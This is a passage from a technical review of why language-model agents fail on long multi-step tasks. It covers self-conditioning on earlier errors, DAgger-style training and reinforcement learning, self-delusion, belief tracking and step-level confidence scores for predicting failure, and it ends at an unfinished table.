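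The rewritten history should have helped if the visible error had been the main problem. Some of the loss may have occurred because the model did not return to an entry that the history marked as done. But most of the loss was on other entries, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for it.

Their other experiment used AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. After an agent had written to a database, the researchers chose whether the change was really there and, independently, whether the confirmation message reported success or failure. The models then completed these shares of the tasks:

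| Message in the history | Change missing from the database | Change present in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Reports success | 28% | 49% |
| Reports failure | 45% | 38% |

The true message gave the better result in both columns. Part of the difference may come from wording, since only the failure message stated outright that no data had changed. Still, the results suggest that a record of a real failure helps an agent, so deleting errors from the history is a risky remedy for self-conditioning.

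### Repeated mistakes in agent runs

Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks by rereading failed runs that other researchers had annotated. They searched for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes or misjudged their progress because of their own earlier output. They estimate that roughly 20% of failures on the GAIA questions, 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) and 33% on WebShop (online shopping) resembled self-conditioning.

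These figures are much weaker evidence than the results from planted errors. The researchers note that judging whether a step was correct is subjective in such tasks. They also examined only failures, so they could not tell how often agents make the same kinds of mistake and still succeed.

A model may also repeat a mistake without having seen the earlier one. In *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026), two small models, Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B, each made 24 independent attempts at each maths and programming problem. Depending on the model and the problem set, 40% to 78% of wrong answers produced the same result or error message as an earlier wrong answer to the same problem. An agent that repeats a failed search three times may do so only because that search is its most likely output each time.

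Agents also recover from many mistakes. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, identified 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs and found that agents corrected 725 of them without help, often within a few steps. Agents corrected 55% of errors on desktop tasks (using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5) and 33% on web tasks (using GPT-5).

Duan and colleagues found that after recovering from one error, agents tended to handle later errors of the same type better. Perhaps agents follow the example of a corrected mistake in the history, while an uncorrected one makes them more likely to repeat it. But they only observed these runs, and an agent that recovers twice may just be a stronger model or have an easier task.

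Long histories do not explain every breakdown. In Vending-Bench, agents run a simulated vending-machine business over millions of tokens, and every model has some runs where it falls into loops and rarely recovers. The Vending-Bench paper reports no clear connection between these breakdowns and the context window filling up.

### When failing runs diverge from successful ones

In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) controlled for task difficulty by comparing successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task. The data come from the Toolathlon benchmark, where 22 models, the best of them Claude 4.5 Sonnet, attempted 108 tasks three times each. For each task, Lee listed the tools used in more than half of the successful runs by other model families. A run's score is the number of tools it shares with that list, divided by the number of different tools in the run and the list combined.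 For example, an agent that uses four of the five listed tools and one other scores 4/6, or 0.67.

Successful runs scored 0.06 higher on average than unsuccessful ones, but the difference became detectable only three quarters of the way through the run. An unusual tool call also raised the chance of another on the next call by 22.7 percentage points, from a baseline of 18.1%.

Lee concludes that deviations reinforce themselves. However, an unusual tool call isn't necessarily a mistake, and an agent that opens five files with an unusual tool makes five such calls in a row. The increase was also nearly as large in successful runs (20.7 points) as in failed ones (24.7). Lee estimates that restarting the lowest-scoring third of runs at the three-quarter mark would raise their success rate by 8.8 points, but nobody has tried this on live runs.

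Lee compared only the names of the tools. An agent that edits the wrong line uses the same tool as one that edits the right line, so the choice of tools may not change until long after the error. This may explain why Lee found a late divergence, while the decisive error came at a median of step 7 in the failed terminal runs that Zhao and colleagues studied.

Signs of trouble in an agent's written reasoning can also appear late. In *Strained Coherence*, Pandya, Zhang and Lyu (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to read complete runs on command-line tasks and flag places where the agent identified a conflict but continued without resolving it. In one run, the agent found that some arrows in its diagram pointed in a direction that broke a rule, and it reversed them without investigating why they were wrong.

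With Qwen3.5-35B as the agent, 15 of 16 flagged runs failed, compared with 13 of 28 unflagged ones. In the flagged runs that failed, the first flag came a median of 84% of the way through the run. With Gemma 4 31B, 75% of flagged runs and 55% of unflagged runs failed, a difference that could be due to chance. Counting words such as "however" and "wait" distinguished failed Qwen runs from successful ones about as well as the flags did. Pandya and colleagues did not check the flags against human judgments.

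Coding agents sometimes go wrong after finding the right answer. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 914 failures in which agents edited the right part of the code but submitted a wrong fix. In 11% of them, the agent had written something close to the reference fix and then spoiled it, and in five cases the earlier version matched the reference exactly. Agents spoiled good fixes equally often in short and long failed runs, so the problem doesn't seem to require a long history or an accumulation of errors.

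In another 29%, the agent edited the file at least three times and none of those edits survived. This pattern was more common in longer runs, as self-conditioning would predict. But longer runs also give the agent more chances to make three edits, and difficult bugs take more steps.

Chen and colleagues cite Kim and colleagues' study as evidence that failures cluster at one stage of a run instead of spreading evenly across its steps. But the stages in that study are types of work, namely searching for files, reading code and editing it. An agent can make a bad edit at step 5 or at step 50, so failures that cluster in one stage could still be spread evenly across steps.

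## Training agents on the states they reach themselves

Developers often fine-tune agents on successful runs by an expert, usually a person or a stronger model. As in the flight-booking example, these runs rarely show how to continue after a mistake. One remedy is to let the agent act during training and teach it what to do in the situations it reaches.

### Why more demonstrations may not help

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained simple controllers to play two video games. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, the track floats in space and the kart can fall off. A controller that learned only from a human driver's laps did not improve with more laps, because they were nearly all alike and did not show how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always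 jumped well before reaching an obstacle. The learner often got stuck right against an obstacle because the demonstrations did not show how to get free.

Language-model agents also drift away from the experts they imitate. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured this drift in two models trained on runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They converted the history at each turn of a programming task into a list of numbers representing its content, then compared the learners' histories with Claude's. The distance between them fell until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and kept rising after that. This measure also picks up harmless differences in style, so a growing distance does not show that the learners' histories get worse.

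### How DAgger works

DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", comes from the same paper by Ross and his co-authors. A "state" here is the situation in which the learner has to act, which for a language-model agent is the whole history.

1. Train a first learner on the expert's runs.
2. Let the learner act, and record every state it visits.
3. Have the expert label each of those states with the action it would take there.
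4. Add the labelled states to all the earlier data, and train a new learner on everything.
5. Repeat from step 2, and finally keep the learner that performs best in validation.

In the postage example, the learner's search-and-replace command ends without output. The expert might label the history at that point with "reopen `weights.py`", but the run continues with the learner's own action, changing the price. The expert therefore also labels later histories, in which the price is per kilogram and the weight is still in grams.

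A weak early learner may spend most of its time in states that a better one would never reach. To avoid this, the expert can take some of the actions in the early rounds, as long as its average share of the actions falls towards zero over the rounds. In the racing game, 15 rounds of DAgger, each one lap long, produced a controller that never fell off the track.

### What DAgger guarantees

Under certain conditions, DAgger replaces the quadratic growth in plain imitation's total error with proportional growth. Let $J$ be the expected total cost of a run, $T$ its number of steps, and $u$ the recoverability parameter (the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert then takes over). Let $\varepsilon_N$ be the error rate of the best single policy on the states from all $N$ rounds. After enough rounds, at least one of the learners $\hat{\pi}$ satisfies

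$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\varepsilon_N + O(1)$$

where $\pi^*$ is the expert and $O(1)$ is a constant that does not grow with $T$. For a run of 100 steps with $\varepsilon_N$ = 1% and $u$ = 3, the learner's extra cost is at most 3 plus that constant.

The guarantee is weak if the expert can't recover from the learner's mistakes, since $u$ can then be as large as $T$, which makes the bound quadratic in $T$ again. It is also weak if no policy copies the expert well in the states the learners visit, because $\varepsilon_N$ will then be large. The number of rounds required is roughly proportional to $uT$ with unlimited runs per round. With only a few runs per round, the proof requires on the order of $u^2T^2$ rounds.

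Finally, the training method must be "no-regret", meaning that over many rounds its average loss approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that such a method can train on each new batch without keeping all the old data. The usual proofs that a method is no-regret assume a convex loss, but a neural network's loss is not convex in its weights.

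### Letting the expert finish the run

Lauffer and colleagues adapted DAgger to coding agents in a method they call on-policy expert corrections, where "on-policy" means that the data come from the learner's own behaviour. The learner starts a task, and a stronger model, the expert, takes over at a random turn between 0 and 30 and finishes it. In one run, the learner spent 29 turns reading files without finding the bug, and the expert then found and fixed it.

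The researchers keep only runs whose final code passes the tests and train only on the expert's turns. They also discard runs with repetitive behaviour, such as the same action three times in a row. They can select runs by test results because they let the expert finish, and tests can be applied to a completed run but not to a single suggested action.

They evaluated the method on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. The larger learner had 32 billion parameters and had already trained on 2,000 runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was also the expert:

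| Additional training data | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 corrected runs and 961 expert runs | 39.0% |
| 961 corrected runs and 2,000 expert runs | 40.0% |

Replacing a third of the expert's runs with corrected ones, while keeping the total number of runs about the same, helped the learner solve 20 more issues. Training details mattered as much. Also training on the learner's own turns reduced the best result to 31.8%, and keeping the repetitive runs reduced it to 36.4%, although they made up less than 4% of the data.

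Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge that their method loses DAgger's guarantee, because the histories come only partly from the learner. Once the expert takes over, its actions shape everything that follows, so the data contain no examples of how the learner would continue after a correction. They also collected corrections only once, so the recorded mistakes become out of date as the learner changes. They kept only successful runs, which excluded states from which even the expert failed to recover.

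### Mixing expert and learner turn by turn

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the original DAgger algorithm. At every turn, either the learner or the expert acts, chosen at random, and the software records the action the expert would take in both cases. The learners were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the expert was a 30-billion-parameter coding model.

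They compared this with ordinary fine-tuning on the expert's successful runs and with on-policy distillation, in which the learner completes whole runs alone and the expert scores each token it wrote. They also tested a version in which the expert takes over partway and finishes. These are the shares of issues solved on 466 of the SWE-bench Verified tasks:

| Training method | 4B learner | 8B learner |
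|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Fine-tuning on expert runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Expert finishes the run | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Expert and learner mixed turn by turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Reinforcement learning used only 293 training tasks, while the other methods used more than 2,300, so its result is not a fair test of the approach.

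Li and colleagues also measured how far the 4B learner's token probabilities diverged from the expert's on histories the learner produced. With ordinary fine-tuning, this divergence fell from 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to 0.126 as training continued, while with turn-by-turn mixing it stayed near 0.10. The rise is what one would expect if training on expert runs leaves the learner unprepared for the histories it produces itself.

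On-policy distillation trains entirely on the learner's own histories, yet it did worse than mixing, so mismatch can't be the whole explanation. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to early runs in which a weak learner fails before reaching any useful state unless the expert takes some of the turns.

Those same expert turns weaken DAgger's guarantee, which requires the expert's average share of turns to approach zero. The share started at 100% and never fell below 60%. Even in the last rounds, the learner had about a 1% chance ($0.4^5$) of taking any particular five turns in a row, so the data contain few long stretches of the learner acting alone. Training also used only five rounds, for runs of up to 100 turns, and the researchers discarded runs that did not end in a valid submission.

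If we treat the scores within each study as independent samples, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about three percentage points. Most of the individual gains over fine-tuning on expert runs could therefore be due to chance. The combined evidence is stronger, because two research teams found gains at four model sizes.

### Reinforcement learning on the agent's own runs

Reinforcement learning addresses the mismatch by training the agent on its own runs, without an expert. The agent attempts tasks, a test scores each result, and training makes the actions in better-scoring runs more likely. The agent can therefore discover ways to recover that nobody demonstrated.

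In a widely used version called GRPO, the agent attempts the same task several times, and every action in attempt $i$ receives the same credit:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $R_i$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If two of eight attempts succeed, every action in those two gets a credit of +1.73 and every action in the other six gets −0.58. A correct first step therefore gets the same negative credit as a later mistake that makes the attempt fail.

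If all eight attempts fail, every credit is zero and the agent learns nothing from them. This happens 66% of the time when the agent has a 5% chance of success on each attempt, and 92% of the time when it has a 1% chance. Compounding errors make success rare on long tasks, so the reward gives the least information on the tasks where agents most need it.

In *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested a small model on simulated household tasks. It succeeded 43% of the time after fine-tuning on ideal runs and 72.8% of the time after training with GRPO, which uses the model's own runs. Some of that gain may come from finding better strategies than those in the demonstrations, rather than from correcting the mismatch between the demonstrated states and the states the model reaches itself.

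GRPO's success rate was 76.7% on tasks that need at most four steps and 53.5% on tasks that need more than seven. At the end of training, over half of the samples still received almost no credit. At the worst point, more than 40% of actions received positive credit in some runs and negative credit in others, even though the agent took them in identical states. Rewarding milestones, such as picking up the right object, raised success on the longest tasks to 92.9%, but this requires an environment that reports them.

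Starting with shorter tasks is another way to make rewards less rare. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) trained a model on chains of school maths problems in which each answer feeds into the next problem. Training only on chains of five brought no improvement on long chains. Starting with single problems and gradually lengthening the chains raised accuracy on chains of five from 3.6% to 9.8%. The model solved these problems through written reasoning without tools, so the result may not fully carry over to agents.

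Some agent tasks are too slow for this kind of training. *KLong* (2026) calls training on complete runs infeasible when a task can take more than 12 hours, and instead raises the time limit in stages. Sparse rewards can also encourage bad habits. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of how to assign credit to individual actions, cites experiments in which agents settled into repetitive, safe behaviour.

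### Practising recovery from a mistake

Li and Cai (2026), in *ReflectPO*, used reinforcement learning to teach recovery directly. They first measured how often Qwen3-8B made and corrected errors on τ²-bench, where agents serve simulated customers, and on the multi-turn part of BFCL, a test of tool use. Another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, identified the errors and judged whether later steps had fixed them:

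| | τ²-bench | BFCL |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one error | 96.0% | 79.4% |
| Steps with an error | 28.7% | 16.3% |
| Erroneous steps that the agent later corrected | 17.5% | 19.2% |
| Runs with errors in which the agent corrected all of them | 3.4% | 18.0% |

Agents corrected about half of the errors that Duan and colleagues identified, but those agents used much stronger models and worked on different tasks.

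ReflectPO takes eight attempts at each task and looks for points where attempts that began the same way diverge and end with different rewards. A stronger model compares a poor attempt with a better one and writes a hint. ReflectPO then restores the environment to its state after the poor attempt's divergent steps, and the agent continues from there with the hint. The method does the same when an agent repeats itself in a loop.

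Credit for the new actions depends on how much the reward improves over the original attempt. The researchers leave the hint out of the history when they update the model, so the model learns to take the better actions without it.

ReflectPO also assigns credit to the original attempts at each point where they diverge. Suppose three of eight attempts take one action and all succeed, while the other five take a different action and one succeeds. The overall success rate is 0.5, so before scaling, the first action gets a credit of 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 and the second gets 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3.

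ReflectPO raised Qwen3-8B's overall score from 39.6 to 45.4, compared with 41.3 for Reinforce++, a standard reinforcement learning method. Nearly half of the gain over Reinforce++ came from the new way of assigning credit, without any recovery practice. Reinforce++ reduced errors but hardly changed how often the agent corrected them. With ReflectPO, the agent corrected only 2.5 percentage points more of its erroneous steps than with Reinforce++, and about four in five still went uncorrected.

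### Better training without a warning signal

Agents improve when they are trained on corrections made in their own histories, which is evidence that self-induced shift causes some failures. But agents can also fail on long tasks for other reasons. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on four-step table-processing tasks, and it completed none of 20 test tasks with 16 steps.

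The researchers also tested individual steps from states that contained no mistakes. After the fourth step, the model chose correctly 50% of the time, about what it would get by guessing between the two available actions. When the prompt hid the contents of tables that the next step did not need, accuracy rose to 98% and the model completed 18 of 20 tasks. The model had chosen badly in these states because the longer tasks filled the prompt with information it had not learned to ignore, not because of its own earlier mistakes.

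None of these training methods gives the agent an estimate of whether its current run is failing. An expert's label specifies the next action but not the chance of success, and the final reward arrives only after the run ends. The shop agent might learn to reopen a file after a silent edit, which would prevent that error. If it does not learn this, the training does not ensure that it will be less confident about the next edit.

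*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) found that training on longer runs helped agents on tasks that required recovery but hurt them on some tasks that agents trained on shorter runs already solved. On one command-line task, success fell from five of eight attempts to three, while the average run grew from 13 turns to 23. On another, the agent often wrote a working script, noticed a minor formatting issue, and either got stuck making repeated corrections or broke the script.

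## When an agent's picture of its environment is wrong but its confidence is high

The most readily available sign of whether a run is failing is the probability the model assigns to each token it writes. This probability measures how predictable the token is given the history, but not whether the history describes the environment accurately.

### What a token probability leaves out

Whether an action is right depends on the environment state, which the agent may not know. Let $P(s \mid h)$ be the probability, given the evidence in the history $h$, that the environment is in state $s$. The chance that action $a$ is right is then

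$$P(a \text{ is right} \mid h) = \sum_s P(s \mid h)\,P(a \text{ is right} \mid s)$$

In the postage example, suppose that 60% of search-and-replace commands like the agent's find their target. The command prints nothing whether or not it finds the target, so after the empty reply, the probability that `weights.py` returns kilograms is still 0.6. The agent's next edit uses a price per kilogram, which is right if and only if the file returns kilograms, so the edit also has a 0.6 probability of being right. The model may still give the tokens of that edit a combined probability of 0.98. That leaves at most 0.02 for reopening the file, which would have been right in either case.

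The 0.98 does not show that the model misjudges the state. A model could put 60% on kilograms and still almost always write a price per kilogram, because that price is more likely to be right. Similarly, someone betting on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time should bet on heads every time. Token probabilities may still be somewhat lower in failing runs if hard tasks make models both less sure and less successful.

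### Why the error stays hidden

An agent's own statements become part of the text it later relies on. If it wrongly writes that the weights are now in kilograms, its work naturally continues with a price per kilogram, a form that prints "kg" and matching documentation. Its text can therefore become more predictable while the error spreads to more files. The history also doesn't show that an observation is missing, because a file the agent never reopened adds no text to it.

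Token probabilities also vary with wording and length, regardless of correctness. If a model could give a customer the same answer in five equally likely wordings, each has a probability of only 0.2. A command of fifty tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, has a probability of 0.61. Researchers can reduce the effect of wording by sampling several replies and grouping them by meaning. But if every sample assumes that the file returns kilograms, their agreement isn't evidence that it does.

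Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) point out in *Belief-State Engine* that calibration research mostly concerns individual questions. Large models are roughly calibrated on factual questions, but that does not show that they can track a hidden state over many steps.

### Self-delusion

A model that learns by predicting experts can mistake its own actions for evidence about the world. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this "self-delusion" and illustrate it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The model learns from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box, so in this data, opening box 1 is perfect evidence that the prize is there.

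The model then has to choose a box without information about where the prize is. It picks box 1 at random, treats its own choice as if the expert had made it, and predicts with certainty that the prize is there, although the correct probability is still one half.

If $\theta$ is the hidden fact, $a$ the action and $o$ the observation that follows, the mistaken update is

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

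The correct update omits $P(a \mid \theta)$, because an agent that did not know $\theta$ could not have based its choice on $\theta$. The agent should treat its action as an intervention in the causal-inference sense, which means it can learn from the action's effects but not from having chosen it.

The mistake can outweigh evidence from the environment. In another example, a player chooses among five slot-machine arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A model that imitates the expert and pulls arm 3 multiplies the odds that arm 3 is best, relative to any other arm, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. If the arm pays nothing, the odds should fall to a third, so the model ends up doubling the odds that arm 3 is best after a failed pull.

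Ortega and his co-authors show three simulated runs of 20 pulls for each method. Two of the three runs with the mistaken update settled on a wrong arm, while all three with the correct update settled on the best one.

The same thing could happen in the shop. Suppose the demonstrations come from programmers who checked their edits in another window that the recordings don't show. Those who saw kilograms changed the price next 95% of the time, and those who saw grams did so 5% of the time. If the agent changes the price and the model treats this as a programmer's action, the probability it assigns to kilograms rises from 0.6 to 0.97, even though the agent has learned nothing new about the file.

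Ortega and colleagues expect self-delusion to have a small effect when observations reveal the hidden facts. The effect can be large when observations are ambiguous and the agent has no way to learn more. More demonstrations or a larger model do not remove it. The 2024 paper *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* cites self-delusion as one reason a model that predicts an expert well is often a much worse agent than the expert.

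One remedy, similar to DAgger, is to let the learner act and have an expert who knows the hidden facts label each history with the action the expert would take next. If 60% of the learner's silent edits worked during training, the expert would label 60% of those histories "change the price" and 40% "repair the edit". The learner's probability of changing the price would then approach 0.6, which is also the chance that this action is right. Reinforcement learning could pull the two apart by pushing the learner towards whichever action succeeds more often.

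The analysis uses only mathematics and small simulations, so it does not show how strong self-delusion is in current agents. Reinforcement learning on an agent's own runs should weaken self-delusion, because the agent chooses its actions in those runs without the expert's hidden knowledge and gets less reward when it acts on a wrong assumption.

### Whether ensembles or novelty scores would do better

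An ensemble is a group of separately trained models whose disagreement is used to measure epistemic uncertainty. A novelty score measures how far a history lies from the training data. Either might flag an unusual history, such as one full of half-reverted patches.

An alarm is less likely in the original postage example, because many successful runs contain a silent edit followed by another edit, so the history is not unusual. Models trained on the same runs are also likely to learn the same habit. If five of them each assign kilograms a probability between 97% and 99%, they hardly disagree, even though all five are wrong. More demonstrations would not help if the cause is self-delusion, because every model in the ensemble would learn the same bias.

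Both methods are meant to detect gaps in what a model learned from its training data. The shop agent lacks information about the current contents of one file, which the training data could not have included. An ensemble could still help if some of its members had trained on runs where silent edits failed and therefore gave more weight to grams. These expectations come from theory and not from experiments.

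### Measuring the belief itself

Another approach is to estimate the agent's belief and compare it with the truth. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) measures the quality of a belief by the probability it places on the true state. In the shop, where the true state is grams, an agent that is 99% sure of kilograms scores 0.01, while one that followed the evidence would score 0.4. However, it is difficult to find out what an agent believes.

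In *World Model Science*, Song and Cai reconstructed agents' beliefs from interaction logs. They report a gap between action validity and fidelity of 0.857 on GAIA and 0.62–0.68 on simulated airline customer service. These results suggest that agents often take valid actions while holding a wrong belief, but the design is too weak to show how often. The paper doesn't name the models or give the number of runs, and it only outlines the rules for extracting beliefs. The agents never reported their beliefs, so a mistake in an extraction rule would look like a mistake by the agent. On GAIA, the true state comes from the benchmark's final answer, so an agent that has not finished may appear to be wrong.

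Their measurements also predicted failure only weakly. In simulated retail customer service, early signs of trouble predicted later errors with an AUROC of 0.616, about as well as task difficulty did.

Agents may escape wrong beliefs more easily in some environments than in others. *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning* (2025) assumes that an agent updates its belief less accurately the further that belief is from the truth, so it can get stuck. Song and Cai found little sign of this in the household tasks of ALFWorld, where agents left wrong belief states with probability 0.97. But ALFWorld returns "Nothing happened" when an action is invalid, whereas the shop agent's failed command looked the same as a successful one.

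*The belief-action gap in language model agents* compares confidence and belief within single decisions. The model, gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid, with the whole map in view. The researchers interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose a move each time. The average probability of the move it eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of its reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter.

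The model became more confident in its action without forming a clearer internal picture of the state. Classifiers trained on its internal activations identified its location 35% of the time before reasoning and 13% afterwards, when tested on positions they had not seen in training. Yet when the researchers asked the model about the state directly, its answers became more certain as it settled on a move. The model may still have held the location information after reasoning, but in a form that was harder for the classifiers to read.

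Even an accurate measure of belief would miss some mistakes. In three example failures, the model correctly reported that a wall or door blocked its chosen direction and still tried to move that way.

### Having an agent write down its uncertainty

Chattopadhayay and Halder tested GPT-4o on a game with a tiger behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door earns 10 points and opening the other loses 100. Listening subtracts 1 point and identifies the tiger's door correctly only 85% of the time. After one sound, opening the door that seems safe yields an average of −6.5 points. After two sounds that agree, that door has a 0.97 probability of being safe, and opening it yields an average of about 6.7 points.

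When the model received exact probabilities from a separate program, it usually listened again before opening a door, and it succeeded in 38 of 40 games. A version that described its belief in its own words opened a door immediately every time and succeeded in 32 games, the same number as a version with no record of its belief. In a repeat with exact probabilities, the model succeeded in only 21 of 25 games, so the advantage may be smaller than these results suggest. On a larger task with 64 possible states, the three versions did not differ clearly in total reward.

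In *Agent-BRACE*, Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026) instead trained models to express uncertainty. One model keeps a list of claims about the environment, each with one of seven labels from "confirmed" to "unknown". A second model chooses actions from the goal, this list and the latest observation, without seeing the full history. The instructions reserve "confirmed" for what the agent has just observed and "probable" for what it infers. If the shop agent followed these instructions correctly, it would not mark kilograms as "confirmed" before reopening the file.

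The researchers trained both models by reinforcement learning. The acting model earned reward for completing the task. The belief model also earned reward for accurate claims, correct updates and varied use of the labels. The average success rates on three types of text game were:

| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the raw history | 58.3% | 74.0% |
| Agent-BRACE with a plain summary and no belief training | 39.4% | 45.3% |
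| Agent-BRACE with only "confirmed" and "unknown" | 68.3% | 65.3% |
| Agent-BRACE with all seven labels | 72.8% | 79.3% |

Graded labels helped both models. The comparison with the plain summary is less informative because that version also lacked training for the belief model. Agent-BRACE did not always beat reinforcement learning on the raw history, which succeeded 75.5% of the time on cooking games with Qwen3-4B, compared with 69.0% for Agent-BRACE.

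The labels became more accurate during a game but remained poor as probabilities. Singh and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the truth (1 if true, 0 if false). Lower is better, and always stating 50% gives 0.25. The score fell from 0.40 at the start to 0.28 by step 14. That is still worse than always stating 50%, although the paper describes it as better.

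Part of the problem is that the researchers counted "unknown" as a probability of zero. At early steps, 68% of the claims labelled "unknown" were true. The confident labels did much better, with at least 95% of "confirmed" claims judged true. But the judge was another language model that had also supplied some of the training rewards, so the belief model may partly have learned to satisfy the judge.

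### Giving an agent access to a tracked belief

In *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026) separated the problem of using a belief from that of forming one. They wrote programs that tracked the state of three text environments, and let agents query these programs without using up a step. The agents were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with no further training.

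In ALFWorld, the program starts by giving equal probability to each place an object could be. If a spray bottle could be in any of seven cabinets, each gets 1/7. When the agent finds one cabinet empty, the program sets that cabinet's probability to zero and raises the others to 1/6.

Access to the belief generally improved success or reduced the number of steps. It also helped Llama and Qwen more than a memory that recorded only what the agent had seen. When the researchers made some locations much more likely than others, agents found objects sooner when shown the probabilities than when shown a plain list of possible locations, though final success was similar.

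The gains were small where Sonnet already solved most tasks, and larger in BabyAI, a grid world where the agent sees only part of the map. Some of the benefit in ALFWorld came from information the agents otherwise lacked. In one task, Sonnet ran out of steps looking for an egg that was in the bin. With the belief tracker, it found the egg because the tracker used the game's rules about where eggs can be. The memory-only comparison did not include those rules, so its worse performance does not show how much of the gain came from tracking uncertainty alone. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown the value of accurate beliefs but not how an agent could learn them in a realistic environment.

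*EvoBelief* addresses part of that problem by learning rules about how an environment responds to actions. It predicts the result of each action and, when a prediction fails, proposes a testable hypothesis to explain the failure. The hypothesis cannot guide ordinary actions until independent evidence supports it, and later counterexamples can narrow or remove it. A success that came from following a rule does not count as new support for it, which guards against one form of self-confirmation.

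On ALFWorld without a memory of earlier actions, EvoBelief raised success from 42.5% to 66.4% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 44.8% to 76.1% with GPT-5.4, compared with a version that used no learned rules. But a failed prediction can prompt a correction only if the agent observes something unexpected. The shop agent would expect silence after a successful edit, so the silence it got would not prompt one. EvoBelief can also run an experiment when an unanswered question affects a decision, but the shop agent would first have to recognize that it does not know what the file returns.

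## Whether confidence at each step reveals that a run is failing

An agent can be confident in its next action while holding a wrong belief about the environment. Its confidence could still be lower on average in failing runs, and a warning system could use that difference. Several research teams looked for such a difference in 2026 by scoring runs and testing how well the scores predicted the outcome.

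### How to score a step

Some scores use the probabilities that the model computes for each token anyway. Suppose an action has $L$ tokens and the model gave token $j$ the probability $p_j$. The perplexity of the action is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\ln p_j\right)$$

which is 1 if the model was certain of every token and rises as the tokens become less predictable. The maximum token loss, $\max_j(-\ln p_j)$, depends only on the least predictable token. Entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability over the possible tokens at one position. If $q_j(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $j$, the entropy there is $-\sum_v q_j(v)\ln q_j(v)$.

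Perplexity is based on an average over tokens, so it can hide a single doubtful one. Suppose the shop agent's search-and-replace command has 50 tokens, and the model gives each a probability of 0.99 except the one that sets the spacing, which gets 0.2. Compared with a command where every token gets 0.99, perplexity rises only from 1.01 to 1.04, while the maximum token loss rises from 0.01 to 1.61. Token scores need no extra model calls, but the probabilities are unavailable for many closed models.

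Stated confidence is a number that the agent gives when asked, either within its normal reply or in a separate call. Oh and colleagues asked for the probability that the current response or action was correct, while other researchers ask whether the whole task will succeed. A related score, P(True), is the probability that the model assigns to the answer "True" when asked whether a run succeeded.

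The third family measures disagreement between repeated runs of the same task. Researchers can group the final answers by meaning and compute $-\sum_c f_c\log_2 f_c$, where $f_c$ is the share of runs that gave answer $c$. If eight runs give one answer four times and two others twice each, the result is 1.5 bits, compared with zero if all eight agree. For agents that mainly use tools, one can compare the tools instead. If $S$ is the set of action types in the original run and $S_i$ the set in the $i$-th of $m$ repeats, action-set consistency is

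$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{|S\cap S_i|}{|S\cup S_i|}$$

Running a task three more times to compare the answers makes it about four times as expensive. The comparison also gives no early warning of failure, because the runs have to finish first.

### Predicting the outcome of an unfinished run

In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested these scores on five open models with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The agents could search the web and open pages, with a limit of 80 tool calls. They attempted each of 646 questions eight times. The questions came from BrowseComp (facts that are hard to find online), its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-zh, and the text part of Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level academic questions).

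The researchers marked 11 evenly spaced points, from start to finish, in every run with at least 11 steps. At each point, they computed the scores from the steps so far and measured how well each score predicted the final outcome. They did this separately for each of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, then averaged the results.

Stated confidence at the last step had a mean AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through the run, no score had a mean above 0.60, and at 90% of the run all were still below 0.70. The table gives the AUROC of stated confidence for each model, along with results for three of the models on TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks:

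| Tasks and model | 20% of run | 50% | 70% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
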